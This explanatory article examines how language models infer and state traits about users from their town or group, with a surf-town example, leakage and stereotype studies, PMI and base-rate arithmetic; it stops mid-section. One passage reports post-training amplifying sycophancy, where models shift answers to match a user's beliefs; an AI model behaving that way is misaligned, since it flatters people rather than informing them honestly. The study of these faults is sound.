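# Over-generalised claims about people's location and background in language model outputs

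## What counts as an over-generalised statement about a person

Language models, the computer systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes output details about users that the users never mentioned. These are often traits that many texts associate with the user's town, country or social group. A statement is over-generalised if it treats such a trait as true of a person, or of nearly everyone in the group, beyond what the evidence supports.

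Suppose a user lives in a small seaside town famous for its surfing, and a chatbot has the town's name from an earlier conversation. When the user asks for ideas for the weekend, the chatbot begins its answer with "As a local, you probably surf" and goes on to tide times and board hire. It has based this only on the town's name. The user may surf, but could also be a retired bus driver who can't swim, or a nurse who moved there in March for a hospital job.

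"You probably surf" is a problem because "you" turns a fact about a place into a claim about a person, and "probably" puts the chance that the claim is true above 50%. Similar sentences would do no harm. "The north beach is good for surfing" is only about the beach, and "If you surf, Saturday morning looks best" doesn't assume that the user surfs.

### Four forms of the fault

The surfing town can supply a one-line example (all invented) of each form:

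- A generic about a group: "People in your town live for the surf." A generic is a statement about a group with no quantifier, so no "all", "most" or "one in ten".
- A trait asserted of an individual: "As a local, you probably surf."
- An unrequested mention of the user's place or group: the user asks for a birthday message to a colleague abroad, and the draft ends "with love from the surf coast".
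- A silent assumption that changes the answer: the user asks for a beginner's exercise plan and gets one full of paddling drills, with no word about why.

A model's output can mention the user's country unprompted with or without generalising about its people. In *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models*, Col and Chan (2026) gave models the user's country and then a request unrelated to place. When the country was Kyrgyzstan and the request was for a sentence with at least two R-coloured vowels (the vowel in an American "bird"), Llama 3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, produced "Residents of Bishkek often recommend rural routes to reach the nearby rug market". This is an unrequested reference to the user's country that also makes a generic claim about the people of its capital. When the country was Kiribati, another model answered a request for a metaphor about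 time with "Time is a tide in Kiribati", which also mentions the country unprompted but makes no claim about people.

Col and Chan define location leakage as a reference to the user's location in an answer to a request unrelated to location. They count it mainly by searching outputs for place names, and they acknowledge that this misses slang, cultural framing and stereotypes that name no place. This count would miss "As a local, you probably surf" in an answer to a request for weekend ideas. The statement also falls outside the definition, because a request for weekend ideas is related to where the user lives. An audit for location leakage alone can therefore pass a system that makes the plainest kind of over-generalised claim.

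An unrequested mention of a person's location can also be accurate but irrelevant to the request. *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier* (Willison, 2025) describes how the software developer Simon Willison gave ChatGPT a photo of a dog and asked it to dress the dog in a pelican costume. The resulting picture included the costume and a large sign reading "Half Moon Bay", the Californian town where Willison lives. When Willison asked about the sign, ChatGPT's reply cited the look of the original photo and his earlier mentions of the town. A model's explanation of its own output is weak evidence of what caused it, but the town did appear in the summary of past chats that Willison later got ChatGPT to print.

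Silent assumptions are the hardest to catch. Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024), in *Stereotype or Personalization?*, describe a high-school student who asks a chatbot which universities to consider. The student does not state a race but mentions volunteering with an organisation that mainly serves Black communities, and the recommendations shift to fit the race that this detail suggests. Every university on the list may be a sensible choice. An auditor who reads that one answer will find nothing to mark. The fault shows only beside the answer to the same request without the detail about volunteering. ("Assumption" is shorthand here: the output changes as it would if the user had stated the trait. Whether the model holds anything like a belief is a separate matter.)

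### How a language model produces an answer

A language model takes in a text prompt and calculates how likely each possible next word is. It adds one of the likely words to the text and repeats the calculation. CSET's *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example "Mary had a little", which most people would continue with "lamb", as does a model. During training, the model predicts the next word of passages from an enormous collection of web pages, books and forum discussions. A program compares each prediction with the actual next word, and a mathematical procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model to make the right word more likely next time.

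A sentence usually has more than one good continuation. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned", which could continue with "right", "around" or "back". Products choose among likely words with some randomness, so the same question can get different answers. In an audit, a single answer therefore proves very little, whether it is harmless or bad.

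The model's figures are conditional probabilities. A conditional probability is the chance of one thing given another, written P(A | B), and for a language model it is the chance of a word given the words before it. A base rate is the share of a group's members who actually have a trait. It too is a conditional probability, but one about people. Suppose, to continue the invented example, that the town has 10,000 residents and 900 of them surf, and that of 200 web pages about the town, 160 mention surfing. Then:

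P(surfs | lives in the town) = 900 / 10,000 = 9%

P(page mentions surfing | page is about the town) = 160 / 200 = 80%

The 80% figure describes the pages a model trains on. "You probably surf" would be fair to say if the figure described residents instead.

Training a model to predict the next word is not enough to make a chatbot. CSET's *How Developers Steer Language Model Outputs* notes that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, could respond to "What is the capital of France?" with "(2 points)", because the question looked like a line from an exam paper. Developers therefore add a stage called post-training. They first train the model on examples of instructions carried out well, and then on human preferences. People compare two answers and pick the better one, a separate model learns to predict their choices, and developers use its scores to train the chatbot to give answers people would pick.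 CSET argues that, after this stage, it is no longer accurate to describe most models as predicting the next word from internet text alone. Both stages could contribute to an over-generalised claim. The training text may link the town to surfing, and post-training may favour a friendly, personal style that turns this link into a statement about "you".

Most products also put their own text, called the system prompt, in front of the user's message, and the user normally never sees it. Col and Chan used one that opens "You are a helpful assistant for a user in", followed by the name of a country. Kantharuban and colleagues stress that a model's output depends on every part of the prompt, including background details and phrasing that the user never meant as instructions.

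### Three ways a model comes by an attribute

An attribute is a fact about a person, such as location, nationality, age, gender, race or class. The user may state it directly, as in "I live in Half Moon Bay" or "keep in mind, I am Black", which comes from a test prompt written by Kantharuban and colleagues.

A user profile, which is information about the user that a product places in the model's input, may supply it instead. In Col and Chan's experiments, the profile could be a single line giving a country. Commercial profiles contain much more. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail among the possible sources. The summary that Willison printed in May 2025 gave a home town and the topics he had mentioned it in connection with (local elections, restaurants, pelicans), along with the user's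 device, local hour and current country. The country entry included a warning that it might be wrong if the user was connected through a VPN, which can hide a person's location.

The model may also infer the attribute from cues, which are details in a conversation that suggest it without stating it. Jin, Heil and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Personalization in Language Models*, start from the question "What color is a football?" The American spelling suggests an American, for whom a football is brown. If the question used "colour", black and white would be the more likely answer. A reply that ignored the spelling would describe both balls. Changing an answer because of inferred attributes is called implicit personalisation. Dialects, hobbies, organisations and names can all be cues. *Obscured but Not Erased* (2025) reports a test that replaced stated nationalities with typical names in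 a set of questions about social bias. The models made fewer stereotyped errors with the names, but they still made some.

In practice, the line between profile and inference is unclear because software writes much of the profile. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Zannettou, 2026) analysed 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users. The system had created 96% of them unprompted, and 52% contained psychological insights about the user. Most entries (84%) were based directly on what the user had said, but about one in six were not. An auditor who finds an attribute in a profile therefore still has to check whether the user stated it or the software inferred it.

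Memory entries also go out of date. In Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025), a reporter asked ChatGPT for a portrait based on what it remembered, and the portrait included a wedding ring although the reporter was no longer married. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a 2026 announcement of a new memory system, describes a traveller who asked for a dinner recommendation in Singapore and still gets suggestions for restaurants there after returning home. The new system is supposed to revise such entries over time.

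If the user has stated their town, the model can be wrong only in inferring that they surf, but if it has inferred the town from a cue, it can be wrong about the town too. For example, if the cue points to the right town seven times in ten and 9% of the town's residents surf, only about six in every hundred users who give that cue are residents who surf (0.7 × 0.09 = 0.063).

### Why the wording alone cannot settle it

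Someone who moved to the town for the waves may read "as a local, you probably surf" and feel that the chatbot got it right. The nurse may read the same words as a stereotype, or as a sign that the product has been storing information about them. People often want personalisation, which means changing an answer to suit a particular user. OpenAI gives "I live near San Francisco" as a reason to tailor local options to that area, and few people who ask where to get dinner would object. Col and Chan treat leakage as a failure, but they grant that localised answers are highly desirable in many applications.

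Using a person's location is different from inferring a trait from it. A list of restaurants near San Francisco needs only the location to be right, while "You probably surf" also needs the user to fit the town's reputation. This distinction doesn't settle every case. A Black student who writes "keep in mind, I am Black" may well want historically Black colleges on the list, and a model that left them out would serve that student badly. A student who only mentioned some volunteering hasn't asked for this but could get the same list. Removing every trace of identity doesn't solve the problem either, since Kantharuban and colleagues found that answers to requests with no such trace were closer to those White users got than to those any other group got.

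Jin and colleagues conclude that implicit personalisation is neither good nor bad in itself. They consider it helpful when an answer follows American or British usage, harmful when students from different economic backgrounds get answers of different quality, and both when a model gives believers in misinformation the answers they would like. They propose judging each use by whether the changed answer does more good, whether using the attribute breaks a law (on discrimination, for instance), and whether people would accept the practice and have had the chance to consent. An auditor cannot judge this from the answer alone, and also needs the request, the source of the attribute and some knowledge of what the user wanted. Even with all of these, researchers disagree about where personalisation ends and stereotyping begins.

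### The auditor's questions

Faced with "As a local, you probably surf" in a log of conversations, an auditor has to find out:

1. How did the claim arise? Which patterns in the training text tie the town to surfing, and what in the prompt or profile brought them into this answer?
2. Is it true? What share of the town's residents surf, and how does that compare with people elsewhere?
3. Would a person who knew only the user's home town have drawn the same conclusion, and would they have said it aloud?
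4. How often does the system bring up the user's place or profile when the request has nothing to do with either?
5. Does the answer to the same request change with the user's apparent background, even where the text mentions no background at all?
6. How do the users who receive such statements take them?
7. What would make the claims rarer and still leave the surfer with a useful answer about the tides?

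## How word co-occurrence in training text becomes a claim about someone

A model that outputs "As a local, you probably surf" has trained on text in which the town's name and surfing often appear near each other, but seldom on a survey of the town's hobbies. Co-occurrence is a count of how often words appear near each other in a collection of documents. Writers tend to mention what is notable, and training copies the proportions in their text. The town's name in a prompt therefore makes surfing words more probable, and because the model has to pick a word, a high count can lead to a statement about the user.

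### People write about what stands out

A travel writer who visits a surf town has reason to mention the surfing, but not that most residents watch television in the evening, because people do that everywhere. Researchers call this reporting bias, meaning that text mentions things at rates that differ from how often they occur in the world. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) gives the example that news text mentions plane crashes far more than motorcycle crashes, though motorcycle crashes may be more common. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, credit the idea to a 2013 paper by Gordon and Van Durme. They add that "green banana" is much more frequent than "yellow banana" in Google's collection of digitised books, since few writers bother to mention that a banana is yellow.

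*The World of an Octopus* (2021) attributes the bias to the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity, a rule of conversation which implies that people don't usually state the obvious. The effect also occurs in people. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) cites research in which blind people's beliefs about the colours of animals matched the limited colour information in what sighted people say.

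### How 5% becomes 100%

A larger surf town than the one in the earlier example might have 100,000 residents, of whom 5,000 surf. The training text might include 2,000 texts about individual residents, with surfing coming up in 600 of them and no other hobby in more than 200.

| Share | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Residents who surf | 5,000 / 100,000 | 5% |
| Texts about residents that mention surfing | 600 / 2,000 | 30% |
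| Answers that name surfing, if the model always takes the likeliest hobby | surfing (30%) beats every other hobby (10% or less) | 100% |

Reporting bias accounts for the rise from 5% to 30%. Training then keeps the 30%, because the training score depends on predicting the text and not on describing the town. Suppose that surfing comes up in a fraction p of the texts about residents and the model gives it probability q. Under the usual scoring rule the average penalty is

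−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

and it is smallest when q equals p. Here p is 0.30. A model that gave surfing its true share among residents (q = 0.05) would have an average penalty of 0.93 with natural logarithms, against 0.61 for a model that gave it 0.30. So training would push the better-informed model towards the worse estimate of how many people surf.

Real models follow counts like these only roughly. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) describes a test on OLMo 2, a family of models whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the training text. The researchers built simple predictors using only word counts from that text. The models' predictions of verb tense for a given year were closer to the count-based predictions than random baselines were.

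A prompt that contains the town's name, whether from the user's message or from a profile, resembles the 2,000 texts about residents more than it resembles text in general, so the model's next-word probabilities shift toward the words common in those texts. If surfing comes up in 1% of all texts, the name raises its probability thirtyfold.

A setting called temperature controls how much randomness goes into the choice of word. At temperature 1, the software picks words according to the model's own probabilities, so about 30 answers in 100 name surfing. At 0.5, it squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 100%. If seven other hobbies have 10% each, surfing then gets 0.09 / (0.09 + 7 × 0.01), or 56%. At 0, the software always picks the most likely word. If a hundred residents picked at random ask for weekend ideas at that setting, all hundred read that they surf, though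 only about five do.

The arithmetic is very simplified. It treats the share of texts that mention surfing as the chance that the model names surfing as someone's hobby, but a real model also draws on text about other coasts, hobbies in general and perhaps the town's many non-swimmers. If the training text includes a survey figure for how many residents surf, the model may give that figure when asked for it, but a user who wants weekend ideas isn't asking for it.

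### Pointwise mutual information

Raw counts are a poor measure of association, because common words turn up near everything. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this by comparing how often two words appear together with how often they would if they had nothing to do with each other:

PMI(town, surfing) = log₂ [ P(town, surfing) / (P(town) × P(surfing)) ]

P(town, surfing) is the share of texts that contain both. Dividing the numerator and denominator by P(town) simplifies the PMI to log₂ [ P(surfing | town) / P(surfing) ]. Surfing appears in 30% of the town's texts and 1% of all texts, so its PMI is log₂ 30, or about 4.9. A PMI of zero means no association, and each extra unit doubles the ratio. If cooking appeared in 10% of the town's texts and 8% of all texts, its PMI would be only 0.3, although far more residents cook than surf.

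Two properties of PMI matter for an audit. It contains no information about residents, so surfing's PMI would still be 4.9 if half the town surfed or nobody did. It is also unreliable for rare words. If falconry appeared in two of the 2,000 texts and in one of every 50,000 texts overall, its PMI would be 5.6, higher than surfing's, based on only two texts.

### Tracing an association in open training text

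An auditor who suspects that a claim comes from the training text can count how often groups and traits appear together in a corpus (a collection of text), then compare those counts with the model's probabilities and with the real share of people who have each trait. Makers of commercial models rarely publish their training text, so researchers have done this mostly with open models and open corpora.

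An auditor who chooses word pairs from a few striking outputs will find striking counts, so the pairs need to be chosen with care. In *Re-contextualizing Fairness in NLP*, Bhatt, Dev and colleagues (2022) studied stereotypes of Indian regions and religions by pairing group names with words for jobs, behaviour, food and clothing. They kept the pairs that appeared together in at least one sentence of IndicCorp-en, a corpus of 54 million sentences from Indian news and magazines. Six annotators from different parts of India then judged whether society at large held each pair as a stereotype, regardless of their own beliefs. All six marked "Tamilian" with "mathematician", and four marked "Bihari" with "labourer". Of the 2,556 regional pairs, 2,083 got no mark from anyone.

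The more annotators marked a pair as a stereotype, the more often it occurred on average in both IndicCorp-en and Wikipedia. Bhatt and colleagues also gave two language models of the time sentences to complete, such as "Biharis are most likely to work as", and checked whether the paired word was among the five most likely completions. It was more often among them as annotator agreement rose, apart from a slight dip for one model at the highest level. The model with more Indian text in its training data reproduced more of the stereotypes. The team kept only pairs that occur together in print, so the method misses stereotypes that people hold but don't write down. They also didn't check whether, for example, Punjabis really are more likely to farm.

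For jobs and gender, official statistics make it possible to compare training text and model outputs with the real workforce. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) retrieved a sample of 100,000 documents for each of 220 occupations from Dolma, the training corpus of the first OLMo models, which contains three trillion tokens (words or parts of words). They counted male and female words in the same sentences as the job title. They then had the models continue openings such as "On a typical day, the" followed by the job title, collected more than three million responses, and compared both sets of results with US labour statistics. Women were less represented in the text than in the workforce, and only 28 of the 220 occupations appeared more often with female words than male ones. The outputs of OLMo 7B before post-training closely matched the text, but with slightly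 fewer women.

That design separates two gaps which an auditor might otherwise lump together. The gap between workforce and text is what writers contributed, and the gap between text and output is what the model added. (How far models exaggerate real differences between groups is a question for the next section.)

In an earlier study, *Cross-Care*, Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024) used the same procedure and got a much less clear-cut result. They counted how often the names of 89 diseases appeared within 250 tokens of words for racial, ethnic and gender groups in The Pile, an 825-gigabyte corpus. They then measured the probability that models trained only on The Pile gave to sentences of the form "[disease] patients are usually [group] in America", using ten wordings. For each disease, they ranked the groups by text count, by model score and, for the 15 diseases with usable official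 data, by actual prevalence.

In the text, White was the most frequent racial group for 87 of the 89 diseases. The models usually ranked Black or White first, and their top group generally agreed poorly with the top group in the text. Their rankings had almost no correlation with actual prevalence, so although they mostly matched the text more closely, especially for gender, that match could still be weak. The rankings also varied with language more than one would expect if the models had stable knowledge of who gets ill. Meta's Llama 2 70B, which had a different training mix, ranked White patients first for all 89 diseases in Chinese and French, and Black patients first for all 89 in Spanish.

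Part of the mismatch may come from how words were counted. "White" in a medical text is often the first half of "white blood cells", and the team had to drop a tool that might have distinguished the uses because it was too slow for so much text. An auditor counting mentions of Reading or Nice would have the same problem, because both place names are also ordinary words.

In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) followed the association through training by testing copies of OLMo 2 and of Pythia, an older open model family, saved at many points along the way. They used two standard sets of sentence pairs, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. One pair contrasts "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" with the same sentence about "diligent" people. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, adjusted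 for length. For each pair, the team also compared PMIs in a sample of the model's own training text. In the Italy example, they subtracted the PMI of "Italy" and "diligent" from the PMI of "Italy" and "lazy". They counted words as together if they were within 40 words of each other, and added one to every count, which slightly reduces the falconry problem.

The model tended to show a stronger stereotyped preference on pairs with a larger PMI difference, even after the team controlled for word frequency and sentence length. The correlation was absent before training and consistently present from step 2,000 onwards. In the smallest OLMo 2 model, the bias score rose most steeply within about the first 7% of pre-training, when the model also made its basic gains in predicting text. Yahia and colleagues suggest that the model acquires stereotypes as part of learning which words go together, which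 would explain the shared timing.

All of these methods average over many pairs. *OLMoTrace* (2025) can be used on a single sentence in a chat log. It searches the full training data of certain OLMo models, up to 3.2 billion documents, for passages that match the model's output word for word. It could show an auditor every document containing a phrase like "live for the surf". However, a match doesn't prove that the document caused the output, and a claim can have a source that shares none of its wording. *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* (2024) traces the foods and clothes that a model names for different cultures, and separates memorised items from those the model generalised from weaker associations or carried over from another culture. For Yemen, one analysis put the carried-over share at about 21%, and a search for "Yemen" near those items would find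 few matches.

### When a detail affects an unrelated answer

A detail in the prompt can influence the output through word associations even when it is irrelevant to the request. Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) named this semantic leakage in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*. When they gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, "He likes yellow. He works as a", it continued with "school bus driver". Another prompt said that a man liked koalas, and the output gave his favourite food as eucalyptus leaves. Semantic leakage differs from location leakage, in which the output mentions the user's location, because a leaked association may never name the detail it came from.

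To measure leakage, the team wrote 109 prompts containing an irrelevant detail, such as "koalas", and paired each with a control prompt without it, such as "His favorite food is". Software measured how close each answer was in meaning to the detail. A pair scored 1 if the answer to the full prompt was closer, 0 if the control answer was closer, and 0.5 for a tie. The Leak-Rate is the average of these scores, expressed as a percentage. With no leakage it would be 50%, so a Leak-Rate of 75% does not mean that three answers in four contain a leak.

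All 13 models leaked, with Leak-Rates from 66.8% to 78.1% on one measure of similarity and up to 85.5% on another. The Llama models leaked most at temperature 0. This fits the surfing arithmetic, since always choosing the most likely word gives a modest association its greatest effect.

Smaller models may leak less simply because they respond less to context. Smilga (2025), in *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage*, tested four sizes of Qwen2.5 and found the least leakage overall in the smallest, although the second-largest often leaked more than the largest. When the prompt described a house painted black, green, brown or orange, the smallest model added the same tree in the yard each time, while the largest added a ghostly figure for the black house and a squirrel for the brown one. Smilga regards leakage as a by-product of associations that also make the text richer.

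*Guilt by Association* (Chen, West and Gonen, 2026) tested whether leakage is a clumsy inference about a person, such as that someone who likes yellow might enjoy driving a yellow bus. The 738 prompts came in three versions. The first used a pronoun to refer back to the same person, the second repeated the name ("Henry likes koalas. Henry's favorite food is"), and the third changed the name ("Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is"). Henry's taste in animals is no evidence of Michael's favorite food, yet all nine models had Leak-Rates well above 50% when the names differed, and four of them leaked more than when the names matched.

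The same team then tested the idea on gender, using 124 places, jobs and activities that people associate with women or men. Some prompts had a person use the place ("Someone shopped at a cosmetics store") and others only had the person pass it ("Someone walked past a cosmetics store"). The model had to give the person's likely gender. Walking past something associated with women raised the share of "female" answers from 14.2% to 34.8%. Averaged over all items, passing by shifted the answers 73% as much as shopping or taking part did.

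Chen and colleagues conclude that leakage does not come from an attempt to build a coherent profile of one person. Their results show that leakage can occur without such a profile, but a profile may still contribute, since taking part had a larger effect on gender than passing by did. The prompts were also only a sentence or two long, and eight of the nine models were small, with at most eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so the size of the effect in a long conversation with a 2026 product is unknown. If a user mentions that a cousin has moved to the surf town, and a later answer is written as if the user surfs, the cause may be the town's presence in the conversation rather than a mistake about who lives there. An auditor who checks only the details users state about themselves would miss this cause.

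### Does the count cause the claim?

A model has no associations between towns and hobbies before training, so any it has afterwards came from the data. But a correlation between co-occurrence counts and outputs does not show which property of the data was responsible, and several findings suggest that how often two words occur together is only part of the explanation.

Köksal, Yalcin and colleagues (2023), in *Language-Agnostic Bias Detection in Language Models with Bias Probing*, compared 30 nationalities and other group labels in BERT, an early language model from Google. For each label, they measured how positive the training sentences containing it were, and how much inserting it into a neutral sentence changed the sentiment that a classifier read from the model. The two measures had a correlation of 0.59, which they take as strong evidence of a causal link. That correlation accounts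 for about a third of the variation (0.59² = 0.35). "Turk" and "Vietnamese" appeared in equally positive training sentences, yet the model's sentiment scores for them were −0.48 and +0.03 respectively.

Word frequency can also look like a stereotype. A model may rate "All women are lazy" as more likely than "All women are diligent" because "lazy" is the more common word. Pikuliak, Beňová and Bachratý (2023) tested for this in *In-Depth Look at Word Filling Societal Bias Measures* by putting other groups into the StereoSet sentences. For race and nationality, the RoBERTa model chose the stereotyped word in 61% of the original sentences and in 58% of those about randomly chosen other groups. Much of the apparent bias against particular groups was therefore a general preference for certain words, though the remaining difference was small but consistent. An auditor studying the surf town should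 also test other towns as controls. If the model also tells people from an inland farming town that they probably surf, the surf town's reputation doesn't explain the claim.

This criticism also applies to the 2026 results, since Yahia and colleagues used StereoSet and a revised CrowS-Pairs. Their controls for word frequency address part of it, but they didn't swap in other groups. Also, 50% is not a reliable baseline for these scores. On the nationality pairs of CrowS-Pairs, the small OLMo 2 model chose the stereotype 38% of the time before training and 51% of the time after 20,000 steps. The 51% looks unbiased on its own, but the rise from 38% shows that training had an effect.

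Model outputs sometimes contradict the co-occurrence counts. In *Seeds of Stereotypes*, Hansen, Andersen and colleagues (2024) counted how often 18 diseases appeared near words for race in RedPajama, an open imitation of the training data for Meta's first Llama model, and compared the results with patient descriptions from GPT-4. Black patients with high blood pressure were slightly overrepresented in the text and hugely overrepresented in GPT-4's output. Hispanic patients with tuberculosis were underrepresented in the text, yet GPT-4 still produced too many of them. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training data, so RedPajama is a stand-in and may differ from it in ways that matter. Hansen and colleagues also suggest that a model could link a group to an illness through a third idea, such as poverty, even if the group and the illness rarely appear in the same passage. In the surf town example,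 a model could link the town to "beach" and "beach" to surfing, so counting how often the town appears near "surfing" would understate the connection.

Word co-occurrence explains less about the answers of the largest models, which by 2022 no longer gave green as the typical colour of bananas. Liu and colleagues asked models for the typical colours of 521 objects. Picking the colour that most often precedes the object's name in Google's books was right 36% of the time, and small models did about as well. PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, reached 65% when given five examples, and about 81% on objects with a single typical colour. Larger versions of PaLM gave answers closer to human judgements and slightly further from the book counts.

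That is evidence against a crude version of the account, in which a model can only repeat its most common phrases. It gives less reason to trust what a model says about people. A model can work out that ripe bananas are yellow from many recipes, stories and botany pages, and there is one right answer. The training text may not include the share of a town's residents who surf, and no amount of text about the town can establish whether a particular resident does.

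The most direct way to test whether training data causes stereotypes is to change the data and train again. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 models that differed in their data recipe but shared all other settings. The changes had inconsistent effects on stereotype scores, although removing identifiable bad sources should lower the scores if the stereotypes came from them. Removing Reddit brought gender scores closer to 50% on both sets of sentence pairs, but it raised race scores on one set and lowered them on the other. Blending two corpora had no consistent effect either. The StereoSet score was 61.0% with only the first corpus and 61.9% with only the second. Blends with a quarter or half of the second scored between those figures, but the blend with three quarters scored 63.5%. Keeping only the top tenth of documents by a quality rating raised one corpus's CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 points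 and lowered another's by 1.9.

Some of these changes in score may be noise. In a separate comparison of ten models that differed only in their random starting point and data order, the overall CrowS-Pairs score varied by 3.9 points, and the score for physical appearance, which is based on 72 pairs, varied by 19.4. Most of the differences between recipes are no larger than this variation. But the broad profile of stereotypes survived every recipe, which fits the idea that the associations are spread throughout ordinary writing rather than coming from a single source. A sharper test, which this experiment did not include, would be to remove the sentences that link particular groups to particular traits. For the surf town, that would mean deleting the 600 texts, retraining the model and asking it about the weekend again.

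### What post-training changes

Post-training mostly leaves such associations in place, as measured by sentence probabilities. Yahia and colleagues located the stereotypes inside three small models by first scrambling the internal signal for the group word ("Italy"), which weakened the preference for the stereotyped sentence. They then restored the original signal at one point at a time to see where the preference came back. These points were nearly the same before and after post-training, and signals copied from the untuned model into the tuned one restored the preference about as well as the tuned model's own. Post-training changed the strength of the preferences modestly and in no consistent direction. For professions, the preference rose by 14% in OLMo 2 and fell by 9% in Llama 3.2.

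Measures of what models write show more mixed results. In the occupation study, Thaler and colleagues found that the post-trained versions of OLMo mentioned women more evenly overall, but the jobs typically associated with women and with men remained so. In *Cross-Care*, no form of post-training reliably brought the rankings closer to real disease rates, and the chat version of Llama 2 70B ranked Black patients first for 86 of the 89 diseases in English, up from 70 in the base model.

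Leakage tends to increase with post-training. Gonen and colleagues found more of it in the chat and instruction-tuned Llama models than in their base versions, with a statistically significant difference for every size but one. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) reports a similar increase in a related fault, where models change an answer because of a hint in the prompt, such as what the user believes. The internal pattern behind this was faint in the base models, and post-training amplified it three- to fivefold, although the evidence comes from a single family of models.

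Post-training plausibly leaves the link between the town and surfing about as strong as before but makes the model more responsive to everything in the prompt, including the town's name. Nobody has directly tested this for places. If this is right, a base model could have the association without causing problems, and claims about the user would appear once the same model was trained as an assistant and given the user's home town in its instructions.

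## Checking a claim against real differences between groups

Groups differ, and a person's group is evidence about that person. A resident of a surf town is more likely to surf than someone from elsewhere, and if a user mentions being 80, "you're probably retired" is a safe guess. A chatbot that ignored such facts would make worse predictions about people and give them worse advice.

Suppose that 5% of the town's residents surf, as in the last example, and that 1% of people elsewhere do. A chatbot asked for weekend ideas could add a line with the surf forecast, which would help one reader in 20 in the town and one in 100 elsewhere. Everyone else could skip it in a second. The line may well be worth adding for the town and not for other places, even though few residents surf. But that only justifies offering the forecast, not telling residents "You probably surf", which would still be false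 for 19 in 20 of them.

An auditor needs to know both how common the trait is in the group and how much more common it is there than elsewhere. A claim about the group can look well founded because the trait is much more common there, yet be wrong because most members do not have it.

### Distinctive traits and common traits

The distinctiveness ratio is how common a trait is in a group divided by how common it is outside the group:

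distinctiveness ratio = P(trait | group) / P(trait | outside the group)

The idea comes from *Stereotypes* (2016), in which the economists Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues model how people form beliefs about groups. In the model, a person judging a group gives too much weight to the types of people who are more common in it than in a comparison group. The resulting stereotype has what they call a "kernel of truth", because it starts from a real difference between the groups.

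For surfing in the town, the ratio is 5% / 1% = 5:

| | Locals | Outsiders | Ratio for locals | Ratio for outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surf | 5% | 1% | 5 | 0.2 |
| Don't surf | 95% | 99% | 0.96 | 1.04 |

A trait can set a group apart even if most of its members don't have it. For example, surfing could distinguish a town's residents even if 95% of them don't surf. Red hair is a real example. *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics* (Jeoung, Ge and colleagues, 2025) reports that 10% of people of Irish descent have red hair, compared with under 2% of people worldwide. That makes it more than five times as common among people of Irish descent, though 90% of them have another hair colour.

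The last column of the table shows why the error affects some groups more than others. Among outsiders, not surfing is both the most common type and (barely) the most distinctive one, so a stereotype of outsiders as non-surfers would be right 99% of the time. Bordalo and colleagues prove more generally that if two groups have the same most common type, it can be the most distinctive type for at most one of them. If a writer or a model describes each of two such groups by its most distinctive type, at least one description will not fit most of the group. The distortion is worst when the groups are similar, because the description is then based on a difference that involves few people.

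The ratio also depends on the comparison group, which an auditor should record. If 10% of people in the next town along the coast surf, the ratio against that town is 0.5, and not surfing becomes the distinctive thing about the locals. The ratio must also compare people rather than texts. Surfing was 30 times as common in texts about the town as in all texts, but the ratio among people is only 5.

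Whether the two figures support a claim depends on how the claim is worded:

| Statement | What would make it true | With 5% and 1% |
|---|---|---|
| "Surfing is more popular here than elsewhere" | A ratio above 1 | True |
| "Most people here surf" | A share above 50% | False |
| "You probably surf" | A chance above 50% for this user | False, unless the user has revealed more |
| "If you surf, try Saturday morning" | Good waves on Saturday | Makes no claim about residents |

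### Adding a clue about the person

Users usually reveal more than their town. Bayes' rule is the correct way to combine a base rate with a further clue. In its simplest form, it multiplies the odds that the person has the trait by how many times more likely someone with the trait is to give that clue than someone without it.

Suppose a resident asks how to get wax out of a car seat, and that surfers are ten times as likely as other residents to ask this. Before the question, the odds that the user surfs are 5 to 95. Afterwards they are 50 to 95, and the probability is

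50 / (50 + 95) = 34%

So even given the user's town and a strong clue, the user probably doesn't surf. For the chance to exceed 50%, a surfer would have to be more than 19 times as likely to give that clue as a non-surfer. "My board snapped on Saturday" may well be a strong enough clue, although the board could be a snowboard.

The town matters here. If an outsider asked the same question, the odds would start at 1 to 99 and the final probability would be only 9%, compared with 34% for a resident. A system that ignored where people live would miss this difference, which is large enough to affect what it should suggest.

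Two mistakes can make the figure too high. One is counting the town twice. The 5% base rate already accounts for the town, so if the profile gives the town and the user then mentions living there, the odds shouldn't change. The other is measuring the clue's strength in the wrong population. Asking about tide times may be a strong sign of surfing in the country as a whole, but in a seaside town, anglers and dog walkers ask about them too. If surfers there are only three times as likely to ask as other residents, the chance that the user surfs is 14%.

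Nobody knows these base rates exactly, and the model is a poor source for them. Gao and Thebault-Spieker (2026), in *Is Your Chatbot a Tourist or a Townie?*, tested models on more than 12,000 questions about local places. The questions based on census data showed serious weaknesses in handling numbers and in calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right). An auditor should get base rates from a census or survey. If neither exists, the auditor should mark the claim as unsupported instead of estimating a share from how familiar the association feels.

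### Testing models against real survey answers

Surveys let researchers compare models with real people on many traits at once. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) tested "synthetic users", models that play the part of survey respondents. Some product teams and policy analysts use them to save the cost of surveying people.

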